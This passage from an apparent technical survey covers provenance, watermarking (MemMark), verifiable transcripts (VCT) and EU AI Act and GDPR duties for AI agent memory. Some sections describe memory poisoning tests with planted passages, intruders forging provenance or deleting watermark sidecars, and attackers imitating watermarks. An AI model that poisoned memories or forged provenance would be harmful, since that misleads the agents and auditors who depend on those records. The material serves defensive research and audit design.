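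### Trust labels, and authentic records that are false

A MutMem record also has a trust label, which starts as "unverified". The engine can change the label to mark the record as suspect, probably poisoned, confirmed as poisoned or cleared. A poisoned record is one whose text someone planted to mislead the agent. Each label change is signed, linked to the previous change, and includes the hash of the record's content, the engine's confidence and the signals behind the decision. Changing the label doesn't alter the record's text, and clearing a record doesn't remove the earlier suspicion from its history.

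Saidi tested the labels with 500 planted passages, five for each of 100 questions. The engine accepted and kept all 500, with valid signatures. Immediately after they were saved, 100 were still labeled "unverified". The engine relabeled these once related passages had arrived, and by the end all 500 were labeled "probably poisoned". An auditor who asks why an agent relied on one of those 100 must therefore look up its label at the time of the search, not the current one.

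When the search ignored the labels, planted passages appeared in the top five results for 94 of the 100 questions, and the agent answered 40% correctly. Using the labels kept all planted passages out of the top five and raised accuracy to 65%. The engine mislabeled 4 of 18,808 ordinary records. But Saidi had tuned the detector on the same 100 questions, so these results don't measure how well it would recognize unfamiliar material.

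The 500 valid signatures correctly showed which key had signed each passage and that nobody had altered it since, so the cryptography was not at fault. Saidi separates this from truth, because a claim with a valid signature can be false or go out of date. The InterPARES definition of authenticity likewise doesn't require a record's content to be true.

Suppose the designer misheard the phone call, and Halden's accounts office had asked for pounds. The agent's note, "Client wants invoices in euros", could still have a valid signature, an inclusion proof and a strong link to a trusted message from the designer. Its weight might have risen after Halden paid a few invoices without comment. The note would pass every check in MemLineage and MutMem, and an auditor would discover the mistake only by asking Halden.

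## MemMark and VCT: proving origin without trusting the operator's log

Whoever controls a memory store can usually rewrite its provenance along with its records. Zep keeps a fact's list of sources in the same graph as the fact, and Claude Managed Agents keeps each version's author beside its text. An intruder who changes the invoice note in such a store can therefore add a forged source message to match it. *MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) calls such provenance circular because the disputed memory and the fields that certify it come from the same untrusted copy.

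Breaking the circle requires something the intruder can't change or reproduce. MemLineage uses a private signing key. MemMark adds a secret key that influences how the agent writes its memories. VCT, a system for conversation transcripts, requires signatures from both the user and the company that runs the service.

### Hiding an owner's code in arbitrary choices

Zhang and colleagues designed MemMark for cases where the logs are missing or a suspect controlled them, and only a final copy of the store survives. They regard it as a fallback, not a replacement for trustworthy logs.

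A memory system often has several equally good options for which record to update, which notes to link and how to phrase a fact. For example, the consolidation program could just as well have saved the merged invoice note under M2 as under M1. MemMark uses these three kinds of choice to hide a watermark, a 40-bit code that identifies the store's owner. Forty bits allow about a trillion different codes.

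Each choice takes four steps:

1. MemMark asks the model for several acceptable options, four by default, with a weight for each that reflects how strongly the model prefers it.
2. It computes a number, the shift, from the secret key and the context of the choice, which includes the conversation's identifier. The shift looks random to anyone without the key.
3. The shift and part of the owner's code together select one option.
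4. The memory system stores that option in the usual way.

### Two phrasings and one hidden bit

Suppose the model offers two phrasings for the euro note. A is "Halden wants invoices in euros", with a weight of 60%, and B is "Halden wants euro invoices", with a weight of 40%. A simplified version of the method uses ten slots, numbered 0 to 9. A gets slots 0 to 5 and B gets slots 6 to 9.

MemMark starts at slot 0 to hide a 0 and at slot 5 to hide a 1. It then moves forward by the shift, wrapping from slot 9 to slot 0 if necessary, and stores the phrasing it lands on.

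| Shift | Phrasing stored if the bit is 0 | Phrasing stored if the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | A | A |
| 1 to 4 | A | B |
| 6 to 9 | B | A |

If the bit is 1 and the shift is 7, MemMark moves from slot 5 to slot 2 and stores phrasing A. Someone with the key can later recompute the shift, see that the store contains A, and conclude that the bit was 1. With a shift of 0 or 5, both bit values lead to A, so the stored phrasing doesn't reveal the bit and MemMark has to encode it in another choice.

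In both columns, six of the ten shifts lead to A, matching the 60% weight the model gave it. The watermark therefore leaves the overall probabilities unchanged, and someone without the key sees nothing unusual. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any number of options, using an argument from AgentMark, an earlier watermark for agents' actions.

The proof covers only the weights that the model reports, which may differ from how often it would have written each phrasing if it had not been asked for alternatives. The model also decides which options are acceptable. If it offered "Halden prefers euro invoices" as an equivalent, the key might select a slightly weaker claim.

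### What a snapshot has to contain

To replay a choice, a verifier needs the options the system rejected, their weights and the context, none of which are in the stored sentence. MemMark therefore hashes the details of each choice and combines the hashes from each session in a Merkle tree. It then signs the root and stores it in a header with the identifiers of the agent, user and session.

Zhang and colleagues tested three situations. In the first, the verifier has a complete external log of these hashes, and in the second, only part of it. In the third, the external log is gone and the verifier has only a snapshot of the store. Each record in the snapshot carries a "sidecar", a block of data containing the details needed for the replay, the record's path to the Merkle root, and the signed header.

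*LoRo-Mark* (2026), a paper on another agent watermark, describes MemMark as identifying the origin of a final snapshot even when the history behind it is unavailable. This works only if the snapshot includes the sidecars. An export that keeps just the text, like a copy of ChatGPT's summary page, can't be replayed. An intruder could also delete the sidecars, leaving the owner unable to prove anything from the snapshot. MemMark still keeps its evidence beside the records, like an ordinary source field, but an intruder without the keys can't forge evidence that passes the check.

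### Recovering the code

The tests used the memory systems A-MEM, which stores linked notes, and Zep's Graphiti. Each ran with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-flash and GLM-5 on LoCoMo's ten long dialogues.

| Evidence available | Share of the 40-bit code recovered |
|---|---|
| Complete log | 100% |
| 90% of the log | 90% |
| 50% of the log | 51% |
| 10% of the log | 8% |
| Snapshot with sidecars | 100% |
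| Snapshot with sidecars, wrong key | 15% |
| Snapshot with signed sidecars but no watermark | 0% |

The version of the store in the last row had no hidden code to recover, so the result does not show that signatures fail. Its signatures could still show who had signed the sidecars.

The headline wrong-key figure is 15%, but in the detailed results it ranges from 15% to 35%, depending on the model and memory system. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so a verifier who recovers a third of the code has learned very little.

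A small memory store can't hold the whole 40-bit code. With Qwen on A-MEM, MemMark hid about 0.048 bits per choice, or one bit in every 21 choices. At that rate, the full code needs more than 800 choices. The designer's few notes about Halden would hold at most a bit or two.

When Zhang and colleagues deleted records, the remaining ones still passed verification, and the verifier reported that others were missing. When they altered records, the verifier reported a mismatch, and recovery of the code fell from about 90% after light editing to just under half after heavy editing. Simulated merging of memories also produced a mismatch. A consolidation program that runs outside MemMark could therefore trigger the same report as an intruder's edits, and Zhang and colleagues leave distinguishing the two to future work.

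### The effect on answers

Zhang and colleagues measured how closely answers matched the reference answers. The average score was 0.2816 without the watermark and 0.2804 with it, so the systems kept 99.6% of their score. This average combines a rise on A-MEM, from 0.314 to 0.326, with a fall on Graphiti, from 0.249 to 0.235.

Some of this is probably noise. With Qwen on A-MEM, the version with signatures but no watermark scored 0.332, compared with 0.285 for the unmodified system, a larger difference than the watermark made in any combination. The loss on Graphiti is less likely to be noise, because with Qwen the score fell in eight of the ten dialogues. Operators using Graphiti should expect to lose more than the overall average of 0.4%.

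Searches also found fewer of the relevant records, with the share falling from 59.7% to 53.3% for Qwen on A-MEM. More than half of that drop also appeared with signatures alone, so the watermark may not be the main cause.

### Attribution to a key holder

Recovering the code shows whose key shaped the store. If a copy of the store turned up on a stranger's server with its sidecars intact, the designer could use MemMark to show that it came from their agent.

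MemMark would help Halden much less in the invoice dispute, because the designer holds the keys and could rewrite the notes, generate a new watermark and sign the result. Halden could detect this only with a signed root from before the dispute. Checking the watermark also requires the secret key, so Halden's auditor must either trust the designer to run the check or receive the key. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in its own watermark, which has to assume that key holders are honest because anyone with the shared key can produce evidence. In MemMark, the signature on the session header limits this problem if it is made with a different key from the watermark.

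Rahaman and colleagues also point out that the MemMark tests didn't cover someone who studies many watermarked sessions and imitates the pattern in a new one. In their experiments with agents' actions, such imitation sometimes worked, but almost never when the watermark calculation included a fresh identifier for each session. MemMark's calculation includes conversation identifiers, which should help.

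The recovered code doesn't link a fact to the conversation it came from. The signed header includes a session identifier, as Claude's version history does, but the replay tests only whether the key would have selected this option from the list. If the designer had asked for pounds and the model had offered two phrasings that both specified euros, the replay would still succeed. Zhang and colleagues warn that a valid watermark doesn't mean a memory is true or safe to use. To find out what the designer said, an auditor needs the transcript and a way to confirm that nobody has changed it.

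### VCT: transcripts that keep their branches

People already use chatbot transcripts as evidence in court. *VCT* (Xing, Li et al., 2026) cites *United States v. Rinderknecht*, in which an affidavit used the defendant's questions to ChatGPT to infer intent. It also cites two lawsuits against AI companies, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the plaintiffs submitted complete conversations. Authenticating these records depends on seized devices, admissions, or the assumption that the company's logs are intact. Screenshots are easy to forge, and a shared link may show whatever the server now holds.

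VCT (Verifiable Conversation Transcript) treats each prompt and its answer as one exchange. The hash of each exchange covers both texts, the model's settings, details of any uploaded files, the time, and the previous exchange's hash. Changing an old exchange therefore breaks its link to the next one.

A single chain of exchanges isn't enough, because chat services let people go back and edit a message or regenerate an answer. VCT starts a new branch at that point and keeps the old one:

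```
exchange 1 ─┬─ exchange 2:  "Halden wants euros from March" ─── exchange 3
            │
            └─ exchange 2b: "Halden wants euros from April"
```

Suppose the agent saved a note about March before the designer changed the message to April. An auditor who saw only the edited conversation would think the agent had invented the earlier date. With both branches, the auditor can see that the note matched the original message.

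VCT combines the last hashes of a conversation's branches into one hash for the conversation, and the hashes of all the conversations into one for the account. The server and the user's device both sign the account hash. The device keeps the last account hash it verified and doesn't need to store the conversations. With each change, the server sends the new exchange and the few other hashes needed to compute the new account hash. If the result doesn't match, the device doesn't sign. The server therefore can't alter an old exchange and get the user's signature on the result, and the user can't get the server's signature on a doctored transcript.

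A dishonest server could also show one history to the designer's laptop and another to the designer's phone. To detect this, the two devices synchronize with the server and then compare their signed account hashes directly. Two different hashes, each with valid signatures, are evidence that the server showed the devices different histories.

### Deleting and sharing conversations

When a user deletes a conversation, VCT replaces its hash with a new one computed from a deletion marker, the old hash and the time, and the server can then erase the text. Because the new hash still commits to the conversation's contents, someone with a full exported copy can show that it matches the deleted original. Claude Managed Agents blanks the hash of a redacted version, which makes this check impossible.

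Users can also share selected exchanges. VCT copies these into a separate chain, and both parties sign its last hash. A recipient can confirm that nobody has altered, reordered or removed any of the shared exchanges, even after the user deletes the original conversation.

The recipient can't tell what the user chose not to share. The designer could send Halden the exchange about euros and leave out a later one containing "I may have misheard the currency". The shared chain would pass every check, because it contains no links to the rest of the conversation. Halden's auditor should therefore ask for the whole conversation with proof that it belongs to the signed account.

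### What VCT costs

Xing and colleagues built a prototype in Python and tested it on an account with 20 conversations, first with very short placeholder text and then with text of realistic length.

| | Placeholder text | Realistic text |
|---|---|---|
| Text per exchange | 41 bytes | 21 KB |
| Time for an ordinary change | 1.7–1.8 ms | 8.5–9.1 ms |
| Time to merge changes from several devices | 4.4 ms | 58.3 ms |
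| Added security data, compared with the text | 299% | 0.9% |

The added data took up 20,896 bytes in both cases, so its share depends almost entirely on conversation length. Even the slowest operation takes little time compared with a typical model response. But the measurements leave out network and disk delays, and don't cover accounts that accumulate signed changes over years.

VCT also requires the user's device to take part in every change, so it suits a chatbot better than an agent that works overnight without its user. Each exchange has fields for a prompt, an answer and uploaded files, but none for tool output. If an agent takes Marlow's address from a web page, a developer would have to add that page to the record for VCT to protect it.

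The prototype needs more work before anyone relies on it. For example, it omits the marker bytes that distinguish a record from a pair of hashes in a Merkle log.

### What a valid transcript proves

A valid VCT transcript shows that the user and the server both accepted the record of the conversation and that nobody has changed it since. Halden is neither the user nor the server, so it has to trust that the two didn't collude, and Xing and colleagues don't cover collusion between them. This is still a weaker assumption than the one MemMark requires, because MemMark's designer alone could produce a new watermark. The VCT design also allows account hashes to be published as they are made, which would prevent the user and the server from later inventing an older history.

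The record includes the model's name only as the server reported it. *AEX* (2026), which proposes signed links between requests to a model and its outputs, notes that such a signature doesn't prove that the output is true, that the provider added no hidden prompt, or that a particular model produced the output. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to address the last of these limits with a proof that the response came from the model the provider committed to. Anyone could check this proof on an ordinary processor. These limits matter less for a memory that records the designer's own words, because those words come from the prompt rather than the model's answer.

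### Linking a memory to an intact source

An exact trace can still lead to a false conclusion if someone has altered the source. A check like DerivAudit should reject a memory that overstates what the designer wrote. But if someone first edits the designer's message to match the memory, the memory passes, and its source link still leads to the right message. Xing and colleagues make the same argument about tools that check a model's reasoning, which can find every step valid even if the conversation never took place in that form.

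In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe how the problem grows when agents reuse stored memories. If someone can forge provenance, a conclusion that an agent treats as established may come from a source that nobody verified. They conclude that a reused memory deserves trust only to the extent that an independent check covers it.

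Neither MemMark nor VCT links a memory to the exchange it came from. A developer could add this link by storing the exchange's VCT hash with the memory, much as MemLineage stores a hash of the source. A session identifier would be too vague, because one conversation can have several branches.

Each exchange includes the hash of the previous one, so an exchange's hash also fixes everything before it in its branch. An auditor who traces a fact to the reply "Yes, from March" can therefore confirm which question the designer was answering.

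## European law: duties to keep logs and duties to erase

The harder a log is to alter, the harder it is to remove someone's data from it. This is a legal problem in the European Union, where one memory record can fall under two laws. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs of what certain AI systems do, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have data about them erased.

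### What the AI Act requires

The logging duties apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and its Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The designer's invoicing agent falls under neither, so the Act wouldn't require anyone to keep logs for the dispute with Halden.

Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to cover events relevant to three purposes:

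- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a "substantial modification"
- helping the provider, the company that markets the system under its own name, to monitor it after release
- helping the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to monitor its operation

Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Both must keep them longer if the system's purpose calls for it. The duty covers only logs under their control, and other laws, in particular data protection law, can override it.

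None of these rules apply yet. Amendments signed in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterward, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), do not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

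### Whether a recall or a memory change is an event

Article 12 doesn't mention memory. It lists purposes and leaves companies to work out which events serve them, so what follows is interpretation.

The argument for logging what an agent recalls is strong when those recalls affect decisions about people. Suppose a recruitment agent rejects an applicant because it recalled a note about somebody else with the same name. If the log contains only the application and the result, nobody monitoring the agent can find the cause. The recalled note also fits the Act's definition of input data, which Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page quotes as data on the basis of which a system produces an output.

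Article 12's three general purposes apply to every high-risk system, and an agent that acts on its memory can hardly meet them without a log of what it recalled, even though the article does not explicitly require one. It specifies what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where the log must include the reference database and the input data that led to a match. These correspond closely to a memory store and a recalled record, so a company could reasonably argue that legislators knew how to demand such detail and chose not to demand it elsewhere.

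It is less clear whether Article 12 requires logging memory changes. A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment of the system and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Saving an applicant's phone number is a planned use of memory and affects neither. But if the agent saves the lesson "Reject applicants who can't work nights", it changes how it treats every later applicant. Article 12 covers events relevant to situations that *may* result in a substantial modification, so a log should include at least this kind of write. Since software can't easily tell the two kinds apart in advance, a cautious provider would log every write.

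According to the European Commission's *Recital 71* page, the purpose of record-keeping is to trace how a system performs throughout its lifetime, which supports a broad reading. Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties. The amended Act calls for Commission guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and 26, which could settle the question.

Even on the broad reading, Article 12 does not require content hashes, signatures or saved versions, so a log that its operator could edit without leaving a trace would satisfy the wording.

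### GDPR duties that apply to stored memories

The GDPR already applies, whatever the system's risk class. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use personal data. A company that runs a recruitment agent is normally the controller, and a vendor that stores the agent's memory for the company is normally a processor, which acts on the controller's behalf.

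Under the accuracy principle in Article 5, which the Carter Center quotes, controllers must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data "having regard to the purposes" for which they use it. If Vera moves in June, "Vera lives in Ghent" becomes inaccurate as her current address but can remain accurate as her address until then. Because accuracy depends on purpose, a store that marks old values as superseded can comply, provided the agent doesn't treat them as current. An inference that was never true remains inaccurate even with a date or a "superseded" label.

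Article 5's accountability principle also requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies (Eduverse, *Principles relating to processing of personal data*). The controller therefore needs some record of where a fact came from and what it did about a correction. Two other principles limit that record to the data the controller needs, and allow it to keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as it needs to.

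Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to a copy of the data a controller holds about them, including what a model derived as well as what they typed. If the data came from somebody else, the controller must also provide any available information about its source, which amounts to a modest right to provenance. A page like ChatGPT's memory summary, which leaves out some of the system's memory, would not by itself fully answer a request under this article.

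Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. The controller must then tell anyone to whom it disclosed the data. Thomas Helbing's *Accuracy (Article 5(1)(d) GDPR)* notes that the wording of this notification duty doesn't cover corrections the controller makes on its own initiative, but argues that the accuracy and fairness principles require reasonable efforts to tell recipients about significant corrections. If a background process corrects a fact, the controller could therefore have to notify another company that received the old version.

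Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure, requires controllers to erase personal data "without undue delay" on any of several grounds, such as when they no longer need the data for its original purpose (text as reproduced by ISW Legal). The guide *Article 17 right to erasure right to be forgotten* lists the exceptions, which include complying with a legal obligation and keeping data that is essential for legal claims.

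### One health detail and its copies

Suppose Vera applies for a warehouse job in March 2028 through an employer's recruitment agent, a new high-risk system to which both laws apply. In the chat, she mentions that she has epilepsy. The agent does not shortlist her for a job with rotating shifts. On 20 April, after the employer has filled the job, she asks it to erase the detail about her health.

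| Copy | Content | What erasure involves |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message, 3 March | "I have epilepsy, so I can't work nights" | Removing the first half, or the whole message |
| Fact, 3 March | "Vera has epilepsy and can't work nights" | Removing every version that mentions epilepsy |
| Search index | Numbers computed from the fact | Removing the entry |
| Summary, 9 March | "Good references, days only because of epilepsy" | Writing a new summary |
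| Decision log, 12 March | The summary as the agent read it, and "not shortlisted" | Removing the text, unless an exception applies |
| Nightly backups | All of the above | Removing or disabling each copy |

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list of places where one item can survive, adding shared stores and the lessons an agent draws from experience. The survey also found little testing of whether deletion works in memories that keep changing.

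The right applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable person, so the employer can't satisfy the request by deleting one record. Of the five tests from the invoice example, the same-claim test comes closest to matching the scope of the right. The request covers any stored text that reveals Vera's epilepsy, whatever its identifier, wording or source. That includes a CV that mentions it, even though the CV is separate evidence. The employer can keep "Vera can't work nights" if it still needs that record, because she asked only about her health.

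A lesson such as "Applicants who can't work nights rarely suit warehouse jobs" is a borderline case. It probably isn't information about Vera if it is based on fifty applicants, but if she was the only one, someone who knows that could connect it to her.

The decision log is the hardest copy to deal with. The employer might argue that the AI Act obliges it to keep the log until at least 12 September, six months after the decision, and that the GDPR allows an exception for legal obligations. But the six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise, and the amended Act states that, with two exceptions that don't matter here, it does not affect the GDPR. Each law therefore refers back to the other. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the national data protection authorities, said it was ready to work with the EU's AI Office on guidelines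 about how the two laws fit together.

A sensible reading is that the employer must keep the log entry, but may keep the health detail in it only if the log can't serve its purpose without it. In most disputes an entry such as "read summary, version 2; result: not shortlisted" would be enough. Here the entry would also have to include the words "because of epilepsy", because they are the evidence of possible discrimination on grounds of health.

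Vera may need that evidence more than the employer does. If she is considering a claim, she should ask for a copy of her data before she asks for erasure. She can also ask for restriction under Article 18 of the GDPR, so that the employer stores the data but generally does nothing else with it. The employer would move the exact text of the summary to a locked archive that the agent can't search, and erase it once the claim is over or the deadline for bringing it has passed. The employer could also keep such a copy for its own defense, but it should have to show that a claim is realistic, because otherwise the exception would justify keeping every rejected applicant's medical details.

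### Four ways to erase it

*Deletion along source links* starts from the chat message and removes whatever came from it. This works well for the fact, but the summary has other sources too, so deleting it would also remove the note about Vera's references. A store with a rule like the one in Zep's current documentation would keep the fact if the CV also supported it, which is right when one source is withdrawn but wrong for this request. Software also can't follow a link that nobody recorded, so the employer should search for "epilepsy", "seizure" and the names of common medicines afterward. A word search will still miss a vague phrase like "her condition".

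*Redaction* blanks the text and leaves a tombstone, as Claude Managed Agents does with old versions. If the recall log includes version identifiers, an auditor can still tell which version the agent read on 12 March and that someone blanked it on 21 April. The tombstone is still personal data if it points to Vera, so it needs a retention period too.

*Destroying an encryption key* is the most practical way to extend erasure to backups. The software encrypts each record before storing it and keeps the keys elsewhere. When it deletes a key, every copy encrypted with that key becomes unreadable at once, including copies on old backup tapes. A Merkle log computed over the encrypted records still verifies, because those records have not changed.

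It is hard to decide which key should protect which records. If one key protects all of Vera's data, the employer can't erase the record of her epilepsy without also losing her references and the decision. If each record has its own key, destroying the chat message's key leaves the fact derived from it readable. A developer could instead encrypt each derived record so that reading it requires the keys of all its sources. Destroying the message's key would then also make the fact and the summary unreadable, and the employer would have to write new ones from the remaining data. This method still depends on complete source links, and it doesn't erase unencrypted copies, such as the text in a debugging log.

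In *regeneration*, a model writes a new summary from the remaining evidence. The model must not see the old summary, or it may copy the detail back. If the inputs don't mention epilepsy, the new summary can mention it only if the model guesses it, and a word search would catch that. But the new summary isn't the one the agent read on 12 March.

| Remedy | What an auditor can still prove | What the auditor can't prove |
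|---|---|---|
| Deletion along source links | The linked copies are gone | The fact once existed; no unlinked copy survives |
| Redaction with a tombstone | A record existed, and when someone removed it | What the record contained |
| Destroying a key | The encrypted record is unaltered and in its original place | What it contained; nobody kept a copy of the key |
| Regenerating the summary | Which sources the new summary used | What the old summary contained |

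The employer needs all four, and the order matters:

1. Stop the agent from retrieving the affected records.
2. Give Vera a copy if she wants one, and lock away whatever a claim may require.
3. List every record derived from the message while the links still exist.
4. Delete or redact the message, the fact, their old versions and the index entries.
5. Write a new summary from the remaining evidence.
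6. Destroy the keys to the copies in backups.
7. Keep a list of the erased identifiers, and apply it again whenever someone restores a backup.

The last step is easy to forget. Without it, an employer who restores a snapshot from 15 March to repair unrelated damage also restores the record of Vera's epilepsy.

### Regulators' guidance on hashes and append-only storage

The closest official guidance concerns blockchains, which are append-only databases that many participants copy and check. The EDPB finalised its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* on 7 July 2026. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports very few changes from the April 2025 draft.

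An employer's own signed log isn't a blockchain in this sense, because no other participants hold copies or have to agree to changes. The guidelines partly exclude blockchains run by and for a single organization, though they suggest the same safeguards may help there. Applying the guidelines to agent memory is therefore an analogy, but a fairly safe one, since their reasoning rests on GDPR duties that apply to any technology.

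The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to erase personal data. A company that builds a blockchain from which it can't delete individual data may have to delete the whole chain. If it wants to keep personal data for as long as the chain exists, it has to justify that retention period and document its reasons.

The guidelines discuss three ways to avoid storing readable data:

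- *Encryption.* Deleting the key makes the data unintelligible, but only until someone breaks the algorithm, and only if the key never leaked. Encrypted personal data is still personal data.
- *Hashes with a secret.* The software adds a secret key or a long random value, called a salt, before hashing, and stores it elsewhere. Once the company deletes the secret, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original. Until then the hash is personal data too.
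- *Cryptographic commitments.* These work like a sealed envelope that fixes a text without revealing it. With a "perfectly hiding" scheme, the commitment is useless to anyone once the company has deleted the text and the random value used to seal it.

A health detail is as easy to guess from its plain hash as a phone number is. A long random salt prevents this, because the guesser would have to guess the salt as well.

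Perfect hiding is stronger still. In one well-known scheme, the Pedersen commitment, the software turns the text into a number m, picks a random number r, and stores

C = g^m × h^r

where g and h are fixed public values and the arithmetic wraps around at a very large prime number. For any other text there is some other r that gives exactly the same C. After the employer deletes m and r, C therefore fits "diabetes" as well as it fits "epilepsy", and no amount of computing can tell them apart. While the employer still has both numbers, an auditor can use them to check the text against C. A future quantum computer might let someone forge a different text that matches C, which would weaken the auditor's proof but would not expose Vera.

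The guidelines aren't entirely consistent about hashes. In one place they recommend a keyed hash to prove that data existed, but elsewhere they advise against recording personal data on a blockchain in readable, encrypted or hashed form. Of the three methods, only commitments are missing from that warning, so they have the clearest support.

The EDPB accepts that a correction can sometimes be made by adding a later entry that cancels the earlier one, even though the earlier one remains visible. This method, supersession, suits Vera's old address. When correcting the data means erasing it, as with an invented diagnosis, the company must handle the correction as it would an erasure request. The guidelines also allow anonymizing data instead of deleting it. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), the board announced separate guidelines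 on anonymization at the same time.

### The case for and against permanent histories

A history that nobody can shorten protects people as well as companies. An employer that had discriminated against Vera might use her request as an excuse to destroy the evidence. Permanent records also help after an attack. Lin and colleagues argue that without saved versions, write logs and snapshots, an operator can't reliably trace a planted memory or return to a safe state. The planted text may have spread into summaries long before anyone notices, so a short history may not reach back to the original.

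A permanent history, however, keeps Vera's diagnosis, recorded for a warehouse job she didn't get, and anyone who breaks into the memory store ten years from now can read it. The same survey warns that sensitive content builds up indefinitely in memories without automatic expiry. Most audits concern recent events, so an old health detail becomes less useful while the risk of a leak remains. The EDPB recommends other tools where a company doesn't need a blockchain's strong integrity. Some respondents to its consultation complained that the guidelines "ban public blockchains", but EDPB (2026) set this aside as a general opinion unrelated to the guidelines' substance.

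Ding and colleagues list five properties that an agent's memory should maintain, including that deletions spread to derived records and that provenance is preserved. These two conflict for Vera's summary, because its full provenance includes the message she wants erased.

The two sides mostly want to preserve different things. An unalterable log mainly keeps entries in order and prevents anyone from removing one unnoticed, and neither requires the log to contain readable text. An operator can keep a permanent sequence of entries, each containing a commitment, and put the texts in an ordinary store where it can erase them. MemLineage comes close to this, since its log contains only identifiers and signatures, and each signature covers a random number. If that number is long enough, deleting it along with the stored entry prevents anyone from testing guesses about the text against the remaining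 signature.

This design only partly resolves the conflict. After erasure, an auditor can establish that the agent read something about Vera, but not what it read. The remaining identifiers may still point to her, and if they do, they need a deletion date too. The main decision is therefore how long to keep the texts, which should depend on how long a dispute remains likely.

### A 30-day history and a six-month minimum

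Suppose the recruitment agent keeps its notes in Claude Managed Agents, which guarantees to keep each version for only 30 days after it was written. The 9 March version of the summary could be deleted any time from 8 April, unless it counts as a recent version of a live file. It might be gone before Vera's request on 20 April, and five months before the Act's minimum retention period for the decision ends in September.

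Whether the six-month period applies to saved versions is again a matter of interpretation. It applies to logs that the system generates automatically and that the deployer controls. The employer could argue that a version history is stored content and not a log, or that the vendor controls it. Both arguments have weaknesses, because the service creates versions automatically at every change, and a customer that can export them at any time has a fair degree of control. An entry that reads "summary, version 2" is also of little use if nobody can find out what version 2 contained.

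A deployer should therefore export the history well before the 30 days are up, ideally at each decision. To answer an auditor's questions six months later, the export would need:

- each version's text, identifier, hash, time, kind of change and author
- the tool calls and results that show what the agent read in each session
- who started the session, along with the model and instructions it used
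- for each consolidation run, the input store, the sessions and the resulting files
- all deletion and redaction entries

The texts should be kept in a separate file from the rest of the log and encrypted so that the deployer can erase one person's details without breaking the log. The list of erased identifiers must also apply to any export, because an export is another copy.

Six months is also only a minimum. Where the AI Office supervises a system directly, the amended Act lets it order an operator to retain all the data and documents the Office needs to assess compliance. Such an order would be a much firmer ground for postponing erasure than the general logging duty, because it is a specific legal obligation that names what the operator must keep. The deployer would then have to suspend automatic deletion of those records, which it can do only if it knows where all the copies are.

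## Draft standards for describing memory and moving it between systems

When a company exports its agent's memory for an audit or to change vendors, another system has to interpret the records, and their text alone isn't enough. "Client wants invoices in euros" refers to Halden only while it is in Halden's folder, and the wording doesn't show whether the note is current or superseded. For the new system to treat the note as the same record, the export has to include its identifier, version, status and client. An auditor tracing the note through the move also needs the source evidence, or at least a hash of it, and a log that maps old records to new ones. Several proposals from 2026 cover parts of this, but none is an established standard.

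### An Internet-Draft on memory records

*Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) defines memory as persistent, addressable, machine-readable state that outlasts a single request to a model and stays available to later work under explicit rules. The context window holds a "context projection", temporary text that software assembles for one operation and may cut, reorder or discard, so it isn't memory under this definition. The stored record is authoritative. In the invoice example, the condensed line "Billing: euros, 30 days" would be a projection, and losing it would leave both notes intact.

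The main fields would look like this for the invoice note after the typo fix in session 4:

| Field | Value for the invoice note |
|---|---|
| Object identifier | M1, which never changes |
| Version identifier | M1-v2, which no other version may reuse |
| Scope | Halden's workspace |
| Actor | The agent, on the designer's behalf |
| Provenance | The designer's message, and M1-v1 as the parent |
| Lifecycle state | Active (later perhaps superseded or archived) |
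| Availability state | Available (later perhaps redacted or deleted) |
| Retention state | Retained (later perhaps expired or under legal hold) |
| Validation state | Unverified (later perhaps corroborated or disputed) |

Because the four states are separate, a superseded note can also be under legal hold, which blocks its deletion during a dispute. A change to any state creates a new version, so an auditor may find two versions with the same text. A deletion adds a final version, called a tombstone.

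The rules for moving records are looser. An export must preserve each record's scope or explicitly map it to a new one. Infantado and Leroux only recommend preserving object and version identifiers or documenting how they map to new ones. They define eleven operations, but none for export or import. An importing program would presumably use the "create" operation, which accepts an existing object identifier but not an existing version identifier. The version history would then restart on the day of the move unless the program transferred the old history separately.

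*Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* is an Internet-Draft, a working document hosted on the site of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and submission doesn't mean that the IETF has adopted it. Infantado and Leroux posted this first version on 19 July 2026, and it expires on 20 January 2027. No working group has taken up the draft, and the "Network Working Group" named in its header is a customary default. Infantado and Leroux state that their specification is not an IETF standard, and the source file marks it as an independent submission, a route to publication that doesn't lead to one.

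### A signed record of the text sent to the model

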